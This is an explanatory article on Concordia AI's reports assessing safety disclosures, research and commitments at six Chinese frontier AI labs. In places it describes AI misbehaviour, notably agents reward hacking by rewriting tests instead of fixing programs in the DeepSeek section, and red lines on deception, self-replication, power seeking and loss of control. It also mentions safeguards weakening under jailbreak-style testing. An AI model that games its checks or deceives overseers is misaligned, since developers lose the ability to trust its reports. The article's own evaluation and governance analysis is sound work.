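# Concordia AI's assessments of safety practices at China's frontier AI labs

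## What is Concordia AI, and how does it assess Chinese labs?

Concordia AI (安远AI in Chinese) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Since October 2023 it has published reports on the state of AI safety in China, covering government policy, technical research, expert opinion and the conduct of the companies building the country's most capable models. When the first report came out, Concordia knew of no earlier one that tried to map the whole field. Since 2025 it has also tested models on its own risk monitoring platform.

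Brian Tse founded the organisation and is its chief executive. Tse worked in investment banking at J.P. Morgan before moving into AI safety, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI, and is also a policy affiliate at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's profile, *Brian Tse*, calls the company Concordia Consulting, the name it used for its first report. Kwan Yee Ng, the organisation's other public face, oversees its international work. Ng was on the writing team for the international scientific report on advanced AI safety chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Tse and Ng.

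Besides its research, Concordia does three kinds of work. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), the second edition of the report series, lists these as advising on AI safety and governance in China, building a technical research community there, and promoting international cooperation. Its work has included a day-long forum on safety and alignment at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June 2023, a fellowship for young researchers, and an English-language newsletter. According to Concordia AI, Tse called for international red lines and testing for the gravest risks at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), citing a Politico article, reports that a Concordia delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 on China's approach to AI safety. Google DeepMind has taken part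 in discussions that Concordia hosted.

### Funding and ties

In a conflict-of-interest statement at the end of their report, Zhou, Ng and Tse describe Concordia as an independent institution that is not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group. They disclose that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but do not name the companies or give amounts. They state that none of this consulting was related to the report. DeepSeek, one of the labs Concordia covers, has since paid it for an assessment.

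Concordia receives no government money, but it does have contact with government. It holds the post of deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body overseen by four central government departments. In the May 2024 edition, Concordia reviews the alliance's projects and judges that committee to be the alliance's most active on frontier safety. The edition first mentions Concordia's post some thirty slides later, in the description of the organisation at the end. Concordia has similarly close ties to the labs. Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, spoke at Concordia's safety forum in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, and his lab is one of the developers whose published models Concordia examined in the 2024 edition.

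These ties matter because an assessor that has clients in an industry, or depends on invitations to its meetings, has a reason to go easy on it. Zhou, Ng and Tse counter that taking part in the field helps Concordia understand information that outsiders would misread. Both arguments have some merit. A reader's best protection is that most of the evidence in the reports is public. Concordia keeps its lists of policy documents and safety papers in open databases, so a sceptic can count the entries again. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether Concordia chose its words to spare a client or left a subject out.

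China has few other sources of funding for such work. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites an essay by Nick Corvino, who argues that philanthropy for independent safety researchers is very limited and that commercial providers of safety services depend on paying customers. Foreign nonprofits cannot simply fill the gap, because Chinese law requires them either to register an office or to file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's goals for AI also place serious constraints on individual Chinese companies and scientists. These constraints apply to a Beijing social enterprise too, whoever funds it.

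### The labs and their models

Six developers are the main subject here. Concordia's reports range more widely, taking in Baidu, Tencent, Ant Group and university groups, among others.

| Lab | Model family | Kind of company |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | GLM, earlier ChatGLM | Start-up |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Start-up |
| Alibaba | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud group |
| ByteDance | Doubao and Seed | Internet group, founder of TikTok |
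| Moonshot | Kimi | Start-up |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | Start-up |

Several of these families include open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Maxwell names Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as inexpensive open-weight models that American companies are adopting: Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Qwen, and the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi. Safety assessments matter more for open-weight models because their developers can't control how other people run them. A company that offers a chatbot on its own servers can add guardrails, which are filters and instructions that block harmful requests or outputs, and can tighten them when problems appear. Someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those guardrails and can train it further, so any remaining safeguards have to be in the model itself.

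### What counts as safety

Concordia's reports concern frontier AI, which Zhou, Ng and Tse define by how general a system is and how much harm it could do. They include the most capable general-purpose models, using a definition from the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, and narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering. The definition excludes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a narrow, low-risk system, and GPT-3 as a general model that was already behind the frontier in 2024.

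In this report, frontier risks are risks of severe harm from AI. The main ones are AI helping people mount cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight in ways that people cannot readily stop.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, preventing harm that an AI system causes through accident or misuse, and security, protecting the system from attack and theft. A Chinese company that announces a large investment in AI *anquan* may therefore mean research on loss of control or better protection for its customers' data. Zhou, Ng and Tse write "safety/security" where the sense is unclear. They leave out autonomous weapons and the protection of model weights, data and buildings, but keep two borderline topics, the misuse of models for cyberattacks or weapons and a model's resistance to inputs designed to mislead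 it. Official translations also vary. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that when the Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems for AI *anquan* in July 2024, the official English text used "safety", where some earlier documents had used "security".

A third meaning of safety, content security, dominates Chinese regulation. It means keeping a model from producing output that Chinese rules forbid. Regulators rely on a technical document that the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024. It covers text that violates "core socialist values", discriminatory text and commercial violations. Some of this overlaps with what a Western lab would call safety, especially the part on discrimination. Much of it is political censorship, and China Media Project regards key parts of the official Chinese idea of AI safety as unsafe by the standards of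 freer societies. A Chinese lab's model can do very well on content security even if nobody has checked whether it would help to design a pathogen.

### The editions

Concordia published the roughly 160-page first edition in October 2023, just before the UK summit, where Tse shared it with other attendees. It covered domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert views, the labs' self-governance, and public opinion. Its evidence on the labs came from what they had made public: the ethics principles that many had issued since 2018, the safety measures and evaluations they described when they released language models, and the early steps of an industry association.

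Zhou, Ng and Tse published the 107-slide update in May 2024. They divided company practice into industry alliance projects, the safety of published models, and corporate ethics and governance. For model safety, they read technical papers from Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu and DeepSeek. They had less evidence about the companies' internal arrangements, and relied on AI governance reports from Alibaba and Tencent, an article by Baidu's security team, and remarks by executives. For example, a senior vice president of Ant Group, the payments company, had said that nearly 20% of the staff on its large-model technical team worked on ethics. They could not verify the figure, but they found that all the listed lead authors on a new international standard for testing the security of language models were Ant employees, and counted this as partial support.

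The same edition covers the six labs unevenly. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba appear in the chapter on company practice, while ByteDance appears elsewhere, mainly for its research papers. The edition does not discuss Moonshot or MiniMax, but their omission does not imply criticism or approval of either company.

Early in 2025, Concordia AI published a shorter review of 2024, outside its main series, and changed how it assessed the labs. Companies revealed so little about their internal safety practices that Concordia AI looked instead at the public commitments they had signed, the views their leaders had expressed and the actions of industry associations. This was a sensible response to missing evidence, but a signed pledge only establishes a company's public position, not whether its engineers ran a given test before a release. The review noted that details of implementation remained unclear.

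The third full edition followed in July 2025. That month, Concordia also hosted a safety and governance forum at the government-backed World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to its *Special Edition* on the conference. The fourth edition came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive companion website, as Concordia announced in its newsletter. It continues the count of Chinese safety papers that Concordia has kept in a database since the second edition. EconoTimes notes that the 2026 figures measure published research, not money or staff numbers.

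Across the series, Concordia has worked mainly from public material, namely the technical reports that accompany models, statements by companies and their leaders, and research papers. A technical report contains only what the company chose to print. Papers show who does safety research, but a lab may publish good research and apply none of it to its products. The monitoring platform, which Concordia relaunched in a second version in July 2026, avoids both problems by testing how the models behave, though its results depend on which tests Concordia chooses.

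### Testing that nobody publishes

Chinese labs do have to test their models, whatever they print. Ng, in a talk of October 2024, *AI Policy in China*, sorts the country's AI policy into layers that run from binding regulation to softer measures, and the rules for public chatbots belong to the binding end. Under interim measures of July 2023, any developer that offers a chatbot or image generator to the public must register it with the government. Concordia AI compares the process to licensing and, drawing on a Chinese consulting company and other analysts, describes how it works:

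1. The developer carries out a safety and security assessment, which includes putting a bank of questions to the model. The questions follow the list of risks in TC260's technical document.
2. The developer gives the cyberspace regulators access to the model before launch, and they check its performance themselves.
3. The provincial regulator and the national one, the Cyberspace Administration of China, must both approve before the model can go on the register.

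The first registrations, on 31 August 2023, included Baidu's ERNIE Bot, Zhipu's ChatGLM and a ByteDance model then named Skylark. By the end of 2024 the register held 302 systems, 238 of them added that year.

The TC260 document sets numerical thresholds. For example, a developer must check at least 4,000 samples from the training data, and 96% of them must comply. But Zhou, Ng and Tse found that it has no concrete measures for the "long-term" frontier risks it refers to, such as deception, self-replication and use in cyberattacks or in biological and chemical weapons. TC260 has since covered these risks at more length in a separate governance framework. It issued the first version, which was not a formal standard, in September 2024, and the framework was in its third version by September 2026.

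A lab can therefore have extensive test results on file with the regulator and nothing on its website. It may also run tests that neither the regulator nor the public sees. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which searched for published safety results from nine Chinese developers, acknowledged that companies could have tested in private, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). So a missing disclosure is poor evidence that a lab did no testing. Registration is also poor evidence that a lab tested for frontier risks, since the assessment it requires is mostly about content.

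## What have the labs disclosed about the safety of their models?

Chinese labs have published a fair amount about how they train their models to behave, but very little about whether those models could help someone carry out a serious attack. Concordia reported this gap in its 2023, 2024 and 2025 assessments. In 2026, a few labs began to publish more about specific dangers, especially hacking.

### Findings from 2023 to 2025

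In October 2023, Concordia judged that the labs were largely passive in governing frontier risks. Some had described how they aligned the language models they released that year. They often used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The evaluations they described mostly measured truthfulness and toxic content, not dangerous capabilities.

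Over the following months, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Shanghai AI Lab each published safety details alongside new models. The May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* found some work on making these models follow human intentions and avoid toxic output, but no testing for frontier risks.

Zhipu's paper explained how the company applied RLHF to its ChatGLM models. It focused mainly on intent alignment, which means getting a model to do what the user wants. Intent alignment makes a chatbot more useful, but it does not prevent harm when a user asks for something dangerous, such as malware. The paper treated safety as avoiding harmful or toxic content and content that could provoke controversy, which is close to the regulators' idea of content security. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, had spoken of more ambitious work on "superalignment", meant to ensure that AI shares human values and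 can reflect on its own conduct, but Zhipu had not published any research papers on it by May 2024.

DeepSeek disclosed less. It said in its technical paper for DeepSeek-V2 that its ultimate objective was alignment with human values, but Zhou, Ng and Tse found few concrete safety measures in the paper and no discussion of testing the model on any safety benchmark. Without such a test, readers cannot tell whether the alignment work had any effect.

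Shanghai AI Lab said it had used a new form of RLHF on its InternLM2 model to curb reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its trainers intended. It did not explain how it measured success, and it tested the model mainly for performance. Yet the lab's own researchers had built a suitable safety test, SALAD-Bench, which includes more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harms, cyberattacks and malware. A group at Tianjin University had published another benchmark that covered power-seeking and self-awareness. So by the spring of 2024, Chinese developers could have tested for at least some frontier risks using benchmarks written in China.

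In December 2023 Alibaba published a report on AI governance that discussed robustness, human values and watermarking. Tencent followed in January with one that included a full chapter on value alignment. Zhou, Ng and Tse knew of no earlier major report from a Chinese lab on frontier risks. These reports are evidence that people at the companies understood the problem, but they are not a substitute for test results on a particular Qwen model. Overall, the edition found that companies' internal ethics and governance remained "largely a black box". It does not discuss any model disclosures by ByteDance, Moonshot or MiniMax.

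The July 2025 edition found that only three of 13 developers gave details of safety assessments in their research publications. This is a fairly lenient test, because a developer could pass it by describing an assessment of toxic language. The count also does not measure how demanding the assessments were or how well the models did.

Shanghai AI Lab went much further that summer. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the lab, with Concordia as its partner, published a strategy for reducing risks and results from frontier risk evaluations. Concordia thus helped produce one of the fullest disclosures in the field it assesses. The case also shows that neither Chinese law nor official caution rules out publishing such results, at least for a state-backed lab.

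### GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's agents

Zhipu, by then known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compares the model's hacking ability with that of American models and mentions vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. Z.ai presented this ability as a benefit to defenders and invited open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. It held back the weights at first, and in September Concordia AI described the launch as a staged release. Anyone could download the model by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

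A delay of this kind can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, but it does not help with flaws they miss or with systems whose owners are slow to install fixes. Z.ai acknowledged another limit, that it would not be able to control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Its argument that open models help defenders has some support. Axios notes that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after guardrails on American frontier models had stopped them from helping.

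When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning environments to limit the model's cyber capability, while keeping general coding skills. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Like Z.ai, Moonshot argued that open models also improve security, because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software.

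How much difference this makes depends on which skills remain. Moonshot kept the general coding skills, and ChinaTechNews notes that models that write code, operate software tools and complete long tasks may help users find weaknesses in programs. Anyone with the weights, the right data and enough computing power can also try to train the missing skills back in.

Days before the launch, the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) and other outlets. Moonshot had made its change during training, so it must have decided on it before the proposal came out, though it may still have expected rules of some kind.

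DeepSeek's disclosure concerns a different danger, reward hacking by agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 on how DeepSeek mitigates it. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might, for example, rewrite the tests instead of repairing the program. Reward hacking is relevant to loss of control because an agent that learns to cheat its scoring system is pursuing something other than what its developers intended. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to fix it, since customers do not want an agent that only pretends to finish the work. Describing a remedy for a known fault is a clear advance on DeepSeek-V2's general commitment to human values, but it does not show whether a DeepSeek model would help a user design a weapon or attack a network.

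### Three of 13 developers, or 3.6% of releases?

The research firm SemiAnalysis made the largest outside count of safety disclosures. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine include all six labs covered here, along with Tencent, Baidu and StepFun. China Economic Review gives the main results:

- 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model.
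- Nine releases, or 1.1%, had such a result at or before launch.
- 813 releases had no safety disclosure at all.

By subtraction, another 13 releases came with some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. For instance, a lab might describe its safety training for a whole family of models without giving scores for each one.

Of these figures, the one for results at launch is the most worrying for open-weight models, because a company that finds a problem a month later cannot recall weights people have already downloaded.

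At first sight, 3.6% looks much worse than Concordia's three of 13, which is 23%. But the two figures measure different things.

| | Concordia, 2025 edition | SemiAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Developers | Model releases |
| Total | 13 | 857, from nine companies |
| What qualifies | Details of safety assessments in research publications | A published result matched to a specific model |
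| Number that qualify | 3 (23%) | 31 (3.6%) |

Suppose three companies release 100 models each, and one of them publishes a thorough safety report on a single model. A third of the companies have disclosed an assessment, but only one of the 300 models has a result. A company can also lower its percentage by releasing more models, including small variants that pose little danger. The 31 results might all come from one or two careful companies, or they might be spread across all nine.

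The two counts therefore cannot show whether disclosure rose or fell between 2025 and 2026. SemiAnalysis also went back to 2021, before most of today's chatbots existed, so its average is a poor measure of current practice. Its review ended before Kimi K3.1 Pro launched. The share of releases is more useful for someone choosing a model, because a safety report on one model may not apply to the next. Concordia's figure is better for judging how many companies have any habit of explaining their assessments.

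### How the labs compare with foreign companies

Counting only Chinese releases doesn't reveal whether Chinese labs disclose less than others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares Chinese and foreign companies by having reviewers give them letter grades on several aspects of safety.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) placed Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in its lower tier. Z.ai and the American company xAI had shared more about how they assessed risks than they had for the previous index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already sharing this kind of information. The reviewers still objected that companies paid too little attention to key kinds of risk, did not adequately check whether their tests predicted behaviour outside the test, and used external reviewers who were not independent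 enough.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gives nine grades in each area. For information sharing, three were B- or better and six were D+ or worse, but none was an F. There were four Fs for governance and accountability and six for existential safety, which concerns the most extreme risks. The best grade for existential safety was a D+, so even the companies that share the most information did poorly in that area.

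The institute cautions that its criteria reflect norms, such as voluntary disclosure, that are less common in Chinese corporate culture. A Chinese lab and an American one could run the same tests and get different grades because only the American one published them. The institute's reviewers also commended several practices that Chinese rules require or encourage, and the index mentions binding requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents. An American company that does these things voluntarily may look more responsible than a Chinese company that is required to do them, although the public gets the same protection.

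### Does silence mean neglect?

How much an outsider can infer from a developer's silence depends on how often developers that test also publish. Suppose that half of all developers test for frontier risks. If those that test publish their results 80% of the time, the chance that a silent developer has tested is about 17%. If they publish 10% of the time, the chance is 47%, barely below the 50% assumed at the start. These figures are only illustrative, but much of the dispute over Chinese labs is about which case is closer to the truth.

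Labs probably test for content security but publish few of the results, since they must test their public chatbots to register them. It is less clear whether they test for frontier risks, which the registration tests hardly cover. Labs fill their technical reports with mathematics and coding scores because good scores attract users. A good safety score should also attract some users, particularly foreign businesses, so it is somewhat suspicious when a lab publishes none. But a lab that tested its model and got a bad result would have a strong reason to withhold it. Even a good result can be awkward for a lab, because a model may do well on a test for weapons risk simply by knowing too little chemistry to be useful.

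Norms do not fully explain the other labs' silence either, since Shanghai AI Lab, Z.ai and Moonshot also work under Chinese rules and have all published something about frontier risks or dangerous capabilities. The institute's caveat is a good reason not to treat a low grade as proof of carelessness, but it is not evidence that labs ran tests they have not reported.

The critics' best reply is that outsiders cannot check unpublished tests, so they cannot tell whether a lab tested thoroughly or not at all, or whether the questions were too easy. The institute's reviewers found serious weaknesses in the evaluations that companies disclosed, and there is little reason to expect the undisclosed ones to be better. Chinese regulators may know more, but a foreign company that runs Qwen on its own servers cannot see their files.

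It is fair to criticise the labs for not disclosing safety information, whatever they do in private, but claiming that a particular lab never tested its models requires other evidence. Outsiders can download open-weight models and test them without waiting for the developer to publish.

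## Who does safety research at these labs, and what have the labs promised?

Concordia uses a database of Chinese papers to identify who publishes safety research, and has found far more of this work at universities than at companies. ByteDance was the only one of the six labs that clearly had a qualifying research group in the May 2024 count, and that group's researchers worked in the United States. Five of the six labs have signed voluntary safety commitments, but there is little public evidence that they have kept them.

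### How Concordia counts papers and groups

The database goes back to April 2023 and includes papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. The May 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* specifies that a paper must concern the safety of frontier AI. Concordia sorts the papers by subject. Alignment papers deal with what a model tends to do, robustness papers with how it handles hostile or unusual inputs, and monitoring papers with testing a model or explaining its internal workings. Systemic safety papers cover wider problems such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes.

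To find out who leads this research, Concordia records the last two or three names on each paper, because those people probably guided the work. If the same person is among these names on at least three papers, Concordia counts that person's group as a key research group.

This rule suits universities better than companies. Professors are usually listed last on their group's papers, but a company's technical report may list a hundred employees alphabetically, so the last position means nothing. Companies also have reasons to keep some safety work private, since an attacker could use a full description of a model's filters to get around them.

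The database covers only work on frontier models, so it leaves out many relevant papers on smaller ones. Concordia gives this as one reason interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, makes up such a small part of the database.

The counts do not measure quality either. Concordia tried to judge quality from the senior authors' records. It found that eight of the 11 key groups in May 2024 had a senior author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked among the top 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia acknowledged that these measures are incomplete and out of date.

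### Growth since 2023

| Period | Frontier safety papers | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, from April | About 7 a month | Average |
| 2024, to mid-December | 18 a month | Average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

The averages for 2023 and 2024 are reasonably comparable because both come from the same database, in Concordia AI's review of 2024. Most of the increase came at the end of 2023. Output then held steady through 2024, and Concordia suggested that interest might have levelled off.

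If so, output did not stay level. EconoTimes takes the two later figures from Concordia's July 2026 report. Single months are less reliable than averages because a conference deadline can bring many papers out at once. Concordia may also have changed its selection rules after 2024. Output has clearly grown, but dividing 57 by 18 would not measure the growth precisely.

Concordia's count of key safety research groups fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, even though its data showed more groups taking an interest in safety. The fall reflects a stricter rule that required each group to have three papers. For the May 2024 edition, Concordia dropped five groups, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four.

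By December 2024 there were 24 key groups. Since the number of papers had held steady, Concordia thought that more researchers might be making safety their main subject. The increase may also be due to the longer period the database covered, which was about 13 months in May and 20 in December. If Concordia counted papers over the whole period, a group that wrote two a year would have missed the threshold in May and passed it in December without publishing any faster.

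The number of company groups rose from two to five over the same months. In the July 2026 report, Concordia identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. The other eight include state-backed institutes as well as companies, so company groups were still a small minority. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. EconoTimes does not report the share for the six labs.

### Safety teams at the six labs

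**ByteDance's** Responsible AI team was one of the 11 key groups in May 2024. It worked on watermarking model output and on unlearning, which removes particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, listed one of the team's unlearning papers among the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. Concordia left the team off its chart of Chinese safety groups' locations because the researchers who did the relevant work were in the US. ByteDance was therefore paying for good safety research, but the team's work is weak evidence about the safety work of the people building its models in China.

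In August 2026 ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as Seed, its model-building unit. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), its head is Wang Yinglei, who previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a global data team from 2023, and finds, generates, cleans and checks training data. Selecting data carefully can make a model safer, but TechNode mentions no research on frontier risks. Concordia AI called the department a "new safety department" in the headline of its 15 October newsletter, but "safety" may have a broad meaning here because the Chinese term *anquan* can cover so much.

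**Alibaba.** Alibaba had no key group in May 2024, but some of its researchers study how to supervise models more capable than their supervisors. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a paper from Alibaba's DAMO Academy in which a weak model supervises a strong one. Two strong models first debate each other, and the weak model learns from the debate how to give better feedback to the model it supervises during training. This is research on keeping control of advanced AI, but one paper doesn't show that Alibaba has a permanent team working on it.

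Alibaba published a report on frontier risks in 2023 and has since published another on alignment, content screening and red teaming (testers attacking a model to find its weaknesses), according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* (2025).

Zhipu has talked about "superalignment", but this had not led to a paper by May 2024 and is not evidence that the company has a team working on it.

Neither the May 2024 edition nor the review of that year identifies a safety team at DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. The two company groups that met the threshold in May appear to have been ByteDance's and Microsoft Research Asia's, which would mean the other five labs had none that qualified. The review does not name the five company groups that qualified by December, so they may include groups from one or more of these three labs.

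Companies could clear this up by publishing staff numbers, but such numbers are only useful if the company defines them. Ant Group, for example, claimed that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics. A company could truthfully report 20% if 40 people on a 200-person team did some ethics work. If each of them spent one day a week on it, the effort would equal eight full-time jobs, or 4% of the team. The figure also depends on whether "ethics" includes filtering banned content. Ant had a reason to choose a generous definition, since several prominent Chinese experts were then calling for companies to devote 10% to 20% of staff or funding to safety.

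### What the labs' leaders have said

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has made the strongest public commitment to AI safety. In March 2024 he signed a statement by Chinese and Western experts at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The statement set five red lines for AI: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, also signed, in a personal capacity.

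Zhang also signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Of the eight companies covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), only Zhipu had a leader who signed. A few staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, and the institute found no signatories at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

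At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Moonshot's chief executive spoke of the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions". Concordia's two 2024 publications include no similar remarks by the leaders of DeepSeek, Alibaba or MiniMax.

These statements make it harder for the companies to plead ignorance later, but they don't determine what a company will do when safety conflicts with a product launch. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, two and a half years after Zhang signed a statement that included a red line on cyberattacks.

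### The Seoul and Industry Alliance commitments

| Lab | Seoul commitments | Industry Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Signed, May 2024 | Signed, December 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed, December 2024 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Signed, December 2024 |
| ByteDance | Not signed | Signed through a subsidiary, December 2024 |
| Moonshot | Not signed | Not signed |
| MiniMax | Signed, February 2025 | Signed, December 2024 |

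Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). MiniMax and another Chinese start-up, 01.AI, joined just before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Signatories promise to publish a safety framework for severe risks. They are meant to decide in advance which capabilities or levels of risk would be unacceptable, and what they will do if a model reaches them.

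The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) had 17 signatories. DeepSeek appears in the English list under a literal translation of its Chinese name, "DeepQuest", and MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu. ByteDance signed through its cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine, so it is unclear whether the pledge binds the rest of the group. The signatories made six commitments:

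1. Appoint a leader and a specialised team for AI safety, and manage risks from development to deployment.
2. Red-team models before releasing or updating them.
3. Protect training data and users' data.
4. Secure the hardware and software that models run on.
5. Tell the public about safety measures and about a model's abilities, limits and risks.
6. Carry out research on frontier safety, including the risks of agents and robots.

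Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one, since some of the language is identical. The Chinese version has more on data security and covers open-source releases. Its main omission is the risk thresholds at the centre of the Seoul commitments. It includes only "realistic safety risk baselines", which each company can set for itself.

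China Media Project disputes that the shared language reflects shared aims. Ten of the 17 signatories had a say in a government standard that also requires red teaming, using a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The standard lists political violations as the first risk, so a company could keep its promise to red team by testing mostly for forbidden opinions. The wording of the pledge supports this concern. It asks companies to prioritize a model's general understanding, reasoning and decision-making and its performance in fields such as education, health care and finance, but does not mention biological or chemical weapons. The sixth commitment comes closer to frontier risks because it refers to "uncontrollable elements" in agents.

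The pledge carries no penalties, but companies still have some reason to treat it as a preview of regulation. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and Singer points out that an earlier pledge and set of recommendations from the alliance laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

### The later round

CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), released in July 2025, revises the earlier commitments. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, state-backed labs and think tanks. The framework adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and is stronger on misuse, with a promise to guard against it in high-risk situations. It is weaker on loss of control because it drops the earlier reference to uncontrollable elements in agents.

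AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. But representatives of research institutions launched the framework, and the published text lists no company signatories, so DeepSeek's absence does not show that it refused to sign or withdrew from its 2024 commitments.

### Have the labs kept their promises?

AI Frontiers concluded in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. The evidence on Zhipu, now Z.ai, conflicts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's safety framework as published, with implementation in progress. But the entry that appears to be Z.ai's in the institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) reads "No safety framework publicly found."

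The contradiction probably comes from the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. In *Survey Responses* (2025), companies choose the description that best fits their framework, and one option matches Z.ai's favourable entry almost word for word, so the entry probably came from Z.ai. The reviewers' failure to find a published framework should count for more, because the commitment is to publish one. The institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) adds that Z.ai had said it was developing a plan for existential risk.

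Some companies outside China have also fallen short. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research group METR, counted 12 companies with published policies when 20 had signed the commitments in Seoul or joined later.

There is even less evidence on whether signatories have kept the Industry Alliance commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank that works closely with the alliance, asked them to report on their progress by 15 March 2025. Concordia AI took the request as a sign of serious intent. The academy asked for details of safety teams and test datasets, and pointed companies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as references. In July 2025 it promised further disclosure and testing, and wrote that foreign guests at a conference had praised the results of the voluntary commitments, though such praise is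 not evidence of compliance. A company could partly show that it had kept the first commitment by naming its head of safety and describing the safety team's work.

DeepSeek got an overall grade of D in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025. It was one of three companies to get a failing grade in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), along with xAI and the French company Mistral. The index covers much more than the Chinese commitments, so the failing grade does not prove that DeepSeek broke them.

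Whether a lab signed safety commitments is also a poor guide to what it will do with a particular model. Moonshot signed neither set, yet it removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

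## How did the labs' models perform in Concordia AI's own tests?

In Concordia's first test results, from 2025, models had become much better at dangerous tasks without becoming correspondingly safer. By early 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control was not. Concordia's most detailed published assessment of a model from the six labs covers DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. The model had weaker dangerous capabilities than its strongest rivals, but its safety scores fell sharply when testers tried to get past its safeguards.

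### The framework and the platform

Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab wrote a framework for managing frontier risks in 2025. It covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception and self-replication. They set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risks they consider intolerable. Developers can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further. In the first evaluations under the framework, every recent frontier model fell in the green or yellow zone.

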